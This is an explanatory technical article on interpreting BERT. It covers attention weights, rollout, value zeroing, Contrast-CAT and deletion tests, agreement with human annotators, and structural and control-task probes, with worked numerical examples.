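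| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy / weight | With penalty: accuracy / weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, review sentence forbidden | 50.4% | 90.8% / 96.2% | 90.7% / under 0.01% |
| Physician or surgeon, gender words forbidden | 95.0% | 97.2% / 99.7% | 97.1% / under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject, pronouns forbidden | 72.8% | 100% / 99.7% | 99.9% / under 0.001% |

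The sentiment result is the most striking because BERT could only guess without the review sentence. To reach 90.7% accuracy, it must have been using words that received almost no attention weight under the penalty.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how the trick works in simpler models. A recurrent network passed the forbidden content to neighbouring words before the attention step. A network that could not do this enlarged the forbidden words' vectors, which offset their tiny weights. They did not trace the mechanism in BERT. Because of the blocked attention, information from the forbidden words could reach [CLS] only through [CLS]'s own attention to them, so either the penalty did not apply to some layers or very small weights multiplied very large vectors.

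They also showed three graduate students biographies highlighted with attention weights from the recurrent network, not BERT. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and none when they saw the manipulated weights, although the model still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. The group was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

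These results show that a low attention weight doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a word, especially if whoever trained the model also supplies the visualisation. They don't imply that the weights in an ordinary BERT are misleading, since these models were trained with a special incentive to produce misleading weights.

### Does a position still stand for its word?

Two papers appear to contradict each other about the first premise. Brunner and colleagues report that tokens largely keep their identity through BERT's layers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, report that tokens lose their identity by the middle layers, and conclude that lines between words in an attention picture don't show relations between those words. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the two groups measured identity.

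Brunner and colleagues ran 408 sentence pairs through a BERT-base model without fine-tuning. For the hidden state at each position, they found the closest input vector in the same text. This lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then became steadily less accurate. They then trained a linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix) to turn hidden states back into input vectors, and repeated the lookup on texts not used to train the map. The lookup now found the right token 93% of the time even in the last layer. With 58 tokens in an average text, guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

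Abdelhalim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, between a token's hidden state and its original vector, and report that it "dropped substantially" by the middle layers. Their method resembles the plain lookup, and the results agree. But a drop in similarity does not show that the information is gone. If a layer rotated every vector by 90 degrees, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1), each vector would have a similarity of zero to its original, yet reversing the rotation would recover them all exactly. Unlike cosine similarity, the trained map tests for this possibility.

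The choice of candidates matters too. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states from a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews with the whole vocabulary. In its one detailed example, "ashamed" was the closest word to its own position through layer 9, second in layer 10 and outside the top five in layers 11 and 12. In the last layer, a large share of the review's positions were closest to "scenery", which isn't in the review. Finding the right word in the whole vocabulary is harder than picking it from the same sentence. Fine-tuning probably contributed to the mismatches too, because a sentiment classifier needs only [CLS] from the last layer.

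A word can often be recovered from a vector even when other tokens contributed most of it. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. This last figure is still about six times an equal share, and the position's own token was the largest single contributor in roughly 70% of cases in the last two layers. A line from [CLS] to "good" in layer 12 therefore leads to a vector from which "good" can probably be recovered, although the rest of the review contributed far more to it.

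Abdelhalim and colleagues also report that attention pictures "still appeared linguistically structured" after they shuffled token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores. They give no figures for this result or the one on identity, and no criterion for what counts as structured. (They do give figures for predicting word properties from embeddings, but those results concern probing.) The claim is believable for heads that attend by position, since their diagonal pattern doesn't depend on the words. If it holds more widely, it is a good reason to distrust interpretations made by eye, but not counts that include a baseline, such as those of Clark and colleagues.

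### What a weight does license

An attention weight records exactly how much one value vector counted in one head's average, which is one step in the calculation. Weights measured over many texts and compared with a suitable baseline can also support a claim about what a head tends to do.

Showing that a word mattered for a prediction also requires an intervention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the dispute as open. Its tests shift attention weights and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. These tests use decoders, but equalising a head's weights or deleting a word serves the same purpose in BERT.

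BERT was 97.2% accurate at telling surgeons from physicians when their biographies included gender words, and 95.0% accurate when Pruthi and colleagues trained it without those words. The 2.2-point gap is evidence that BERT used gender, even when the attention picture shows almost no weight on the gender words.

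## How are internal signals turned into a score for each word?

An attribution method gives each token a score for its influence on a prediction, and software usually displays the scores as stronger or weaker highlighting. Scores based only on attention weights leave out the value vectors, the residual connection, the feed-forward step and the classifier. Researchers have added these parts to the calculation roughly one at a time.

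### Combining the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout, which follows attention back from the last layer to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A and then replaces A with

(A + I)/2

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. I stands for the residual connection, so the formula treats each new vector as half attention output and half the token's own previous vector. Multiplying the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left, gives the share of each input token in each final vector.

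In an example with invented attention weights, a two-layer model processes the tokens [CLS], "not" and "good". In layer 2, [CLS] puts 0.8 of its weight on "good" and 0.1 each on itself and "not", so a heat map of that layer would highlight "good". In layer 1, however, "good" puts 0.8 of its weight on "not", while [CLS] and "not" each put 0.8 on themselves. All other weights in layer 1 are 0.1.

| Row of (A + I)/2 | [CLS] | not | good |
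|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **Rollout for [CLS]** | **0.52** | **0.23** | **0.25** |

The share of "not" is 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.23. Rollout therefore gives "not" and "good" almost equal importance, which is more sensible for this phrase than 0.1 and 0.8.

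Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow between a final vector and each input token. Scores from both methods correlated better than raw attention with gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the comparison included no other method besides raw attention, and that the measures used to evaluate the scores all depended on the BERT model being studied. Any measure of faithfulness has to depend on the model, so the lack of other methods in the comparison seems the more serious gap.

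The equal split between attention and residual connection is also inaccurate. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares the length of the vector a token receives from other tokens with the length of the part that comes from the token itself. Rollout implies that other tokens supply about half of the total, but in BERT-style models their share was "considerably below 0.5". A lower share can change the explanation. If attention supplied a fifth of each new vector in the example, "not" would get 0.06 and "good" 0.15, instead of nearly tying.

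### Measuring what a token passes on

Rollout uses only weights, so it has no way to tell a large value vector from a small one. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score a token by the length of αf(x), where α is its attention weight and f(x) is its value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. With invented numbers, [SEP] can have most of the weight and still contribute much less than a word:

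| Token | Weight α | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Length of αf(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| good | 0.2 | (4, −3) | 5 | 1.00 |
| film | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 |

If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, as Clark and colleagues proposed, the vectors [SEP] contributes should be short. But length doesn't reflect direction. If another token contributed a vector exactly opposite to the one from "good", both tokens would get high scores even though their contributions cancelled out.

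*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with an intervention called value zeroing. The method sets one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and recalculates the layer's output for another token. The score is the cosine distance between the old output and the new one.

Suppose the receiving token's previous vector was (1, 1). For simplicity, this example omits normalisation and the feed-forward step. Adding the three weighted vectors from the table to the previous vector gives (2.11, 0.68). Removing [SEP] gives (1.90, 0.40), at a distance of 0.005 from that total, and removing "good" gives (1.31, 1.28), at a distance of 0.105. In a real model, the recalculation includes the omitted steps. Mohebbi and colleagues report that value zeroing beat other methods in three kinds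 of evaluation, all on encoders, but they caution that there is no known correct answer to compare the scores with.

Decomposition handles the same steps with algebra. It treats a token's vector as a sum of parts, one from each input token. Multiplying that sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results, so the parts can be tracked separately. GlobEnc, a method from 2022, extended this decomposition from attention to the whole encoder layer, then combined the layers as rollout does. DecompX, from 2023, keeps the parts separate through all the layers and the classifier, which gives each input token a positive or negative contribution to each label.

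The non-linear function in the feed-forward step makes it hard to divide a signal between words, because applying it to each word's part generally gives results that don't add up to the output for the whole. BERT's function, GELU, turns 1 into 0.84. If that 1 was the sum of 3 from "good" and −2 from "not", applying GELU to each part would give about 3.00 and −0.05, which add up to 2.95. DecompX instead multiplies both parts by the ratio of output to input, here 0.84, which gives 2.52 and −1.68. These add up to 0.84. This split is a convention, because other ways of dividing 0.84 between the two words would also add up.

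### Scores for one label

A review may praise the acting and complain about the plot, and a useful explanation of the label "positive" would separate the words that support it from the words that count against it. Raw attention and rollout cannot do this, because neither uses the classifier's output. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, confirmed this by comparing the token rankings that each method gave for two different labels. The rank correlation was 1.00 for both raw attention and rollout on all four of their main datasets.

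One way to score a token is to multiply each entry of its vector by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that entry, then add up the products. The sum estimates how much the label's score would fall if the vector were zero. In *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to a BERT without a classifier. They use the similarity of two product descriptions as the score to explain, drop negative terms from the sum, and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1. A word gets the highest score of its pieces, so if the tokenizer split "playing" into pieces with scores of 0.1 and 0.8, the word would get 0.8.

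Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with relevance propagation, which starts from the score of one label and passes it backwards through the network. Each step divides the score among its inputs so that the total stays roughly the same. The method multiplies each attention weight's share, called its relevance, by the weight's gradient. It then sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads, and combines the layers much as rollout does. For example, if the weights in two heads had relevances of 0.3 and 0.4 and gradients of 2 and −1, the products would be 0.6 and −0.4, and the average would be 0.3 after setting the negative product to zero. In Han and colleagues' test, the correlation between the rankings for two labels fell to between 0.06 and 0.34.

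Because the method removes negative contributions, it shows which words support a label but hides the ones that count against it.

### Contrast-CAT

Han and colleagues argue that methods based on gradients and hidden states still pick up material that has nothing to do with the label. They show a BERT classifier that correctly rated "It is very slow." as negative. AttCAT, an earlier method that multiplies hidden states by gradients and attention, failed to mark "slow" as important. Their own method compares the text with reference texts to which the model gives the label a probability below 0.001. For this sentence the references included "It is a whole lot of fun" and "Exhilarating, funny and fun." The score of token i is

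I(i) = Σ_ℓ α_i^ℓ Σ_j [∂f_c/∂A_i^ℓ ⊙ (A_i^ℓ − R_i^ℓ)]_j

where, for each layer ℓ,

- A_i^ℓ is the token's hidden state and R_i^ℓ is the reference text's hidden state at that position;
- ∂f_c/∂A_i^ℓ is the gradient of the score f_c for label c;
- ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the sum over j adds up the 768 results;
- α_i^ℓ is the average attention that the token receives.

Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (3, 1), the reference has (3, −1), and the gradient is (0.2, 0.5). Without the reference, the inner sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and more than half of it would come from the entry that is the same in both texts. With the reference, the sum is 0 + 1.0 = 1.0, all from the entry that differs. Multiplying this by an average attention of 0.2 gives a layer contribution of 0.2. The formula pairs tokens by position, so "slow" is compared with the fourth token in the reference,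 which may play a different role in its sentence.

Contrast-CAT repeats the calculation with 30 references to produce 30 score maps. For each map, it removes the highest-scoring tokens one by one and records the average fall in the label's probability. It keeps only the maps whose average fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, then averages them to get the final scores.

### The deletion test

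Researchers evaluate scores in much the same way. They delete the top k% of tokens, run the model again, and compare the label's probability before (y) and after (ỹ) for N texts. Han and colleagues use two measures:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ (y − ỹ)

log-odds(k) = (1/N) Σ log(ỹ/y)

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If deleting the highest-scoring words lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.48, that text adds 0.49 to the AOPC sum and −0.70 to the log-odds sum. Faithful scores should produce a high AOPC and a low log-odds value. Deleting the lowest-scoring words first should do the opposite.

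The table gives Han and colleagues' results for BERT-base when they deleted the highest-scoring tokens first. Each cell shows AOPC and then log-odds, both as the area under the curve for deletions from 10% to 90%. TIS hides groups of tokens and measures how the output changes.

| Dataset | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues | AttCAT | TIS | Contrast-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
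| Amazon | 0.424 / 0.405 | 0.327 / 0.516 | 0.461 / 0.366 | 0.527 / 0.292 | 0.560 / 0.241 | 0.703 / 0.117 |
| Yelp | 0.412 / 0.462 | 0.282 / 0.601 | 0.473 / 0.404 | 0.470 / 0.346 | 0.494 / 0.349 | 0.687 / 0.131 |
| SST-2 | 0.386 / 0.471 | 0.329 / 0.558 | 0.432 / 0.428 | 0.461 / 0.372 | 0.463 / 0.367 | 0.654 / 0.157 |
| IMDB | 0.335 / 0.564 | 0.339 / 0.566 | 0.458 / 0.455 | 0.644 / 0.198 | 0.618 / 0.277 | 0.738 / 0.101 |

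On average, Contrast-CAT was 1.30 times as good as the next best method on AOPC and 2.25 times as good on log-odds. The log-odds figure is hard to interpret because the printed formula gives a negative number whenever the probability falls, but all the published values are positive. Rollout had worse AOPC scores than raw attention on three of the four datasets, so combining the layers does not guarantee better scores.

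The choice of references matters. On SST-2, AOPC was 0.654 with references that the model assigned to the opposite class, 0.433 with random ones and 0.089 with references from the same class.

### How large is the lead?

Contrast-CAT uses a deletion test to discard score maps and is then evaluated with a deletion test. Explanation methods may run the model many times, as TIS also does, but selecting maps by how much the probability falls gives Contrast-CAT an advantage when the evaluation measures the same thing.

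Han and colleagues' own breakdown shows how much the filter contributes. Averaged over the four datasets, AOPC was 0.456 with a single reference, no attention weighting and no filter. Using many references raised it to 0.506, adding attention weighting raised it to 0.556, and then adding the filter raised it to 0.696. Without the filter, Contrast-CAT is only slightly ahead of TIS, whose values in the table average 0.534. With the filter at its loosest setting, Contrast-CAT scored 0.557 on Amazon, just below TIS at 0.560. A fairer comparison would give the rival methods the same filter, or judge all the methods by a test that wasn't used to build the scores.

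In Han and colleagues' results, a rival method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient came last on three of the four datasets, with an AOPC of 0.054 on Amazon. But when they deleted its lowest-scoring tokens first, the AOPC on Amazon was 0.707. Reversing the method's ranking would therefore give scores of 0.707, 0.660, 0.681 and 0.709 on the four datasets, which is better than Contrast-CAT on Amazon and SST-2 and not far behind on the others. A reversed sign in the calculation would produce this pattern. If that is the cause, this much simpler method does about as well as Contrast-CAT on this test.

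### What deletion does to the model

A more basic fault of deletion tests is that they give the model texts unlike any in its training data. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied this problem in BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They scored words with integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at points between a zero vector and the word's actual vector. They then replaced the highest-scoring words one at a time with a marker for unknown words.

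In one of their examples, the classifier rated a piece of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", 99.1% positive. After they masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the rating was still 71.7%. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. The label stayed positive throughout, although the ranking of the words looks reasonable.

The way the words are removed also affects the rating. When Crothers and colleagues deleted the same three words altogether, the rating was 88.0% rather than 71.7%. Sarpong and Commey write that every attribution method depends on certain choices, including what it means for a word to be absent, and they want researchers to report that choice along with the scores. They also cite a mathematical result showing that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

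BERT and RoBERTa were about equally good at classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. Yet masking words never changed RoBERTa's answer for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and there is no reason removing words from a harmless comment should make it toxic. A test that requires the answer to change therefore penalises RoBERTa for stability that many users would want.

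Crothers and colleagues also averaged the hidden states in the second-to-last layer and found that texts moved further from the centre of the ordinary texts as they masked more words. Masking two words in film-review sentences, which averaged about 12 tokens, was enough to put them well outside the training data on two-dimensional maps. They conclude that researchers should not use deletion tests to rank models by interpretability, though they accept these tests for comparing explanations of the same model.

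Testing every method on the same model may not make the comparison fair. A method can score well by choosing deletions that confuse the model, and the test can't distinguish this from removing the evidence. Contrast-CAT's filter selects for a large fall in probability, whatever the cause, and the evaluation deletes up to 90% of a review. Retraining the model without the words, as Pruthi and colleagues did with gender words, avoids unfamiliar inputs. But this tests whether a model can do the task without those words, rather than how much the original model relied on them.

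### Agreement with human annotators

Many studies test whether an explanation is plausible by comparing the scores with words that people have marked. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured plausibility separately from faithfulness. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased sentences, using a balanced set of 2,762 sentences from 14 American news outlets. Trained annotators had highlighted the words that made a sentence biased, on average fewer than 2 tokens out of 31.

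The measure of agreement, AUROC, is the chance that a highlighted token gets a higher score than a token without highlighting, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | [CLS] attention, last layer | Rollout | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
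| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |

Attention alone performs close to random guessing, and adding the gradient helps in every model. The rollout formula printed by Chen and colleagues puts the first layer on the left of the matrix product, which is the wrong order for their matrices. If their code follows this formula, the values in the rollout column do not measure rollout.

Training the models to direct [CLS] attention in the last layer towards the words annotators had highlighted did not reliably make the attention picture more plausible. The attention's agreement with the annotators rose in both RoBERTa models but fell in both BERT models, from 0.523 to 0.476 in BERT-base.

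To test faithfulness, Chen and colleagues masked the highlighted words, which weakened the evidence of bias, and then restored the outputs of a few attention heads to their values for the intact sentence. If a small set of heads recovered most of the difference between biased and unbiased sentences, those heads carried most of the relevant information. The recovered share generally grew with the number of heads restored, up to the maximum of 30 tested, but stayed low in RoBERTa-large. Across the eight trained models, higher agreement with the annotators was not associated with higher recovery. RoBERTa often had good agreement but weak recovery, while several BERT models had the reverse.

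Eight models are too few to establish that the two properties are unrelated. The experiment also does not show whether the word scores are faithful, because it tested sets of heads and never deleted the words that the three scoring methods ranked highest. Low recovery in RoBERTa-large may simply mean that the model spreads the computation over many heads.

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, prefers to test scoring methods mainly by how well they agree with people. He points out that deleting words creates unnatural texts, and that a model can make up for a missing word through other routes, so an important word may appear unimportant. He compared 12 existing methods on BERT-base by how well their top-scoring tokens matched human highlights. On SST-2, rollout had an F1 score of 0.133, compared with 0.258 for random marking, 0.327 for raw attention and 0.350 for the best existing methods.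 On a test of grammatical errors, all 12 methods did worse than random marking, which scored 0.387. This may be partly because each method had to mark up to 15 tokens per sentence, however short it was.

Mihaila's method, ExpNet, is a small network that learns from examples of highlighted words. Its input for each token is the attention between that token and [CLS] in BERT's last layer, in both directions and for all 12 heads. It scored 0.398 on SST-2 without training on highlights from that dataset. This is a good result for plausibility but shows little about BERT's reasons. Users most need a warning when BERT relied on something other than the words people would choose, but a network that has learned to mark those words may keep marking them.

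Agreement with annotators also does not show that highlighting helps anyone. Malkiel and colleagues asked people to evaluate their word scores to measure how well the scores matched human perception. Mihaila leaves it to future studies to test whether ExpNet's highlights improve users' decisions or make their trust in the model more accurate.

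## What does a probe show about a hidden state?

Word scores concern one prediction at a time, whereas a probe tests something more general, such as whether a token's hidden state contains enough information to tell that the token is an adjective. The probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict the property from the hidden state's 768 numbers. They keep BERT's own parameters fixed because training them could change the hidden states to make the property easier to predict, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019).

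To build a probe for parts of speech, researchers run labelled sentences through BERT and save each word's hidden state h from one layer. The probe calculates softmax(Wh), where W has one row of weights per label. Researchers train W to fit the labels, then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences. In an invented example where h has only two entries, h is (2, 1) for "good", and the rows of W are (1, 0.5) for "adjective" and (0, 1) for "noun". The scores are 2.5 and 1, so the probe gives "adjective" a probability of 82%.

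### Reading accuracy by layer

Training a separate probe on each layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) trained probes to predict the number of words in a sentence from the average of its hidden states. The rounded prediction was right for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. Probes for the main verb's tense and for whether the object is singular or plural stayed above 82% accuracy in every layer.

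The falling curve shows that sentence length becomes harder for this kind of probe to recover, but it does not prove that BERT discards it. A rising curve cannot reflect new information about the sentence, because BERT calculates every layer from the input text alone. Later layers can only bring together what the text already determines or make it easier to read out. Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from the initial vectors, before any attention. Tenney and colleagues got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from these vectors, so if a probe reached 97% accuracy in layer 6, only 8 points would come from context.

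Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar also used gradients to find out which tokens the probes relied on. In the upper layers, the probe for sentence length relied mainly on [SEP] and the full stop. Another probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and it did this well only in the upper half of BERT. The researchers also compared each token's hidden state in the original and altered sentences. For the swapped words, the distance between the two states followed the probe's accuracy from layer to layer. This comparison doesn't use a trained probe, so it provides independent support for the probe's layer-by-layer results.

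### A probe for whole parse trees

A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's hidden states reflect all these distances at once. Their probe is a single matrix B, and its predicted distance between words i and j is

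(B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

This is the ordinary squared distance between the two vectors after multiplication by B. Training adjusts B to minimise the difference between predicted and true distances, averaged over all word pairs in each sentence and then summed over sentences. The true distances came from parse trees that people drew up for newspaper sentences, and BERT never received these trees.

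Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are next to each other, but the chef was the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" links directly to "was", while the path from "chef" to "store" goes through "ran" and "to". Suppose the hidden states have three entries: (0, 0, 3) for "chef", (0, 1.7, 0) for "store" and (1, 0, 0) for "was". Suppose also that training has produced a B that keeps the first two entries and drops the third.

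| Pair | Words apart in the text | Links apart in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 6 | 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| chef, store | 5 | 3 | 11.89 | 2.89 |
| store, was | 1 | 4 | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Before the multiplication, "store" and "was" are the closest pair. Afterwards, the distances nearly match the tree. A program draws a tree from these distances by connecting all the words with the shortest total distance. With only these three words, it would join "chef" to "was" and "store" to "chef", leaving out the false link between "store" and "was".

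The example also suggests why squared distances suit trees. The two lines from "chef" meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up (1 + 3 = 4), just as links add up along a path. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones but did not establish why.

A second probe fits the squared length of Bh to a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other, and distances alone do not show this direction.

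| Representation | Links correct | Roots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Average of word vectors, weighted by nearness | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

ELMo is an earlier encoder built from recurrent networks. The untrained layer is the same size as ELMo's but has random parameters, so the 17-point difference between their scores is the clearest estimate of what pre-training contributes. The table has no untrained counterpart for BERT, but BERT's 20-point lead over the best baseline is large. Word vectors without context score low, which indicates that the probe cannot simply learn to parse from a list of words.

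Hewitt and Manning also restricted the number of rows in B. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 rows, so a small part of the 768-dimensional space is enough to recover the trees as well as this method can.

A drawing of such a tree shows BERT's hidden states after they have been transformed by B, which was learned from trees that people drew. Stanford NLP notes that a probe can show only whether a property is present in a form that the probe can extract. The blog post also shows trees with obvious errors, including "the" attached to a verb, although subjects stayed close to their verbs even when several other nouns separated them in the sentence.

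### Do linguistic properties appear in a fixed order?

Tenney and colleagues probed BERT for eight kinds of label, including parts of speech, phrases, the links of the parse tree, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). The probe received only the vectors of the words being labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

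They located each property in two ways. In the first, one probe received a weighted mix of all layers and learned the weights along with the task. The average layer number under those weights gives a centre of gravity. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain in score from each addition. The expected layer is

Σ ℓ · gain(ℓ) / Σ gain(ℓ)

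with the sums starting at layer 1. If an invented model scored 80, 86, 89 and 90 with layers 0 to 3, the gains would be 6, 3 and 1, and the expected layer would be (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 1.5.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, probes identified parts of speech first, followed by phrases, parse links, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software often ran these analyses in the same order, as separate steps. Tenney and colleagues found much the same order in BERT-base, at similar relative depths. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place, then changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

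In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argue that the evidence for this order, which became a standard summary of BERT, is inconclusive. They correlated each task's position in the supposed pipeline with Tenney and colleagues' two measures. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity, a value that could easily arise by chance with eight tasks.

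They also question what the expected layer means. They read the published charts as showing that the largest gain falls in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight. The semantic tasks differ mainly in that smaller gains continue through the rest of the network. A task with equal gains in all 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though it isn't located at any particular layer. A high expected layer can therefore mean that a property is spread over many layers rather than that it appears late.

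Niu and colleagues built a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer and each token. They ran it with 20 random starting points on ten tasks, which they grouped as surface (such as sentence length), syntactic and semantic. The rank correlation between a task's group and its most heavily weighted layer was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The most heavily weighted layer varied between sentences and starting points, but the most heavily weighted token was much more stable. In the tense task, for instance, it was the verb.

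This is fair evidence that surface information is easiest to find in early layers, but poor evidence for any further division between syntax and semantics. Another weakness is that the correlations pool all 30 rounds of training from each run, including early rounds in which the weights had not settled. The method also treats learned weights as a measure of where information is, which raises some of the same doubts as treating attention as an explanation.

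The narrower claim that BERT develops links inside phrases at earlier layers than links around the main verb may hold up better. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida et al., 2025) used the structural probe and the expected layer together on 50,000 simple sentences such as "The concert caused a major stir." It separated the links inside phrases ("a major stir") from those between the main verb ("caused") and the words that depend directly on it ("concert" and "stir"). The links around the verb had the higher expected layer in both BERT-base and BERT-large, and in all four sentence types. In GPT-2, a decoder, the two kinds developed at about the same depth.

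Links inside a phrase usually join nearby words, so part of this order may come from distance in the text. The trees treated as correct also came from an automatic parser. Someya and colleagues propose that BERT makes grammatical errors when it links subject and verb at the wrong depth, too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. Their evidence is 16 errors in one model and 17 in the other, out of 1,000 sentences each, and the pattern looks more like noise because the two models err in opposite directions.

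Even this recent work uses the original BERT models. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar found highly similar patterns in RoBERTa, but ModernBERT could behave differently because most of its layers use local attention. A single sentence usually fits inside the local window, so a structural probe should be as easy to interpret as it is in BERT. For coreference across a long document, probe accuracy might rise in steps at the global layers.

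### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them and use little of the information BERT encodes. For instance, it could memorise that "good" is usually an adjective, and would then need only the word's identity from the hidden state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how well a probe can perform by memorising in this way.

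Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Good" might always have label 17 and "movie" label 4. No language model could have learned these labels in pre-training, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech in ELMo's first layer, the results were:

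| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network's extra tenth of a point on the real task means little, given how well it memorises. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but it was more selective on the second (31.4). This does not settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because the control task is easier when a vector clearly identifies its word. The probe may be more selective on the second layer only because that layer carries a weaker trace of the word.

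Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes effort. Suppose one person has the hidden states and the labels, and a second has only the hidden states. The measure is the number of bits the first person must send so that the second can reconstruct every label. In one version, the first person sends a trained probe and then the corrections to its predictions. A correct label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. A probe that memorises needs many precise parameters, so it takes more bits to send even if its predictions are good. In another version, the first person sends the labels in batches and the second retrains the probe after each one. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early batches poorly, so their labels take more bits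 to send.

On ELMo's word vectors without context, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random labels. The description length, which includes the bits needed to encode the probe, was shorter for the real parts of speech, as it should be (163 kilobits against 267), whereas accuracy alone would suggest that these vectors represent the random labels better. In ELMo's first contextual layer, the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, a far clearer difference than the accuracies of 97.5% and 91.9%.

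The structural probe uses only a linear map for similar reasons, although at full size B has 768 × 768 = 589,824 adjustable numbers. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse more accurately from the same hidden states. That network's success would reveal less about how BERT arranges them.

### Does BERT use what the probe finds?

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available in a hidden state. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". Whether the model uses the information is a more pressing question when the property is a person's gender or ethnicity, but researchers have developed the main test for this on grammar.

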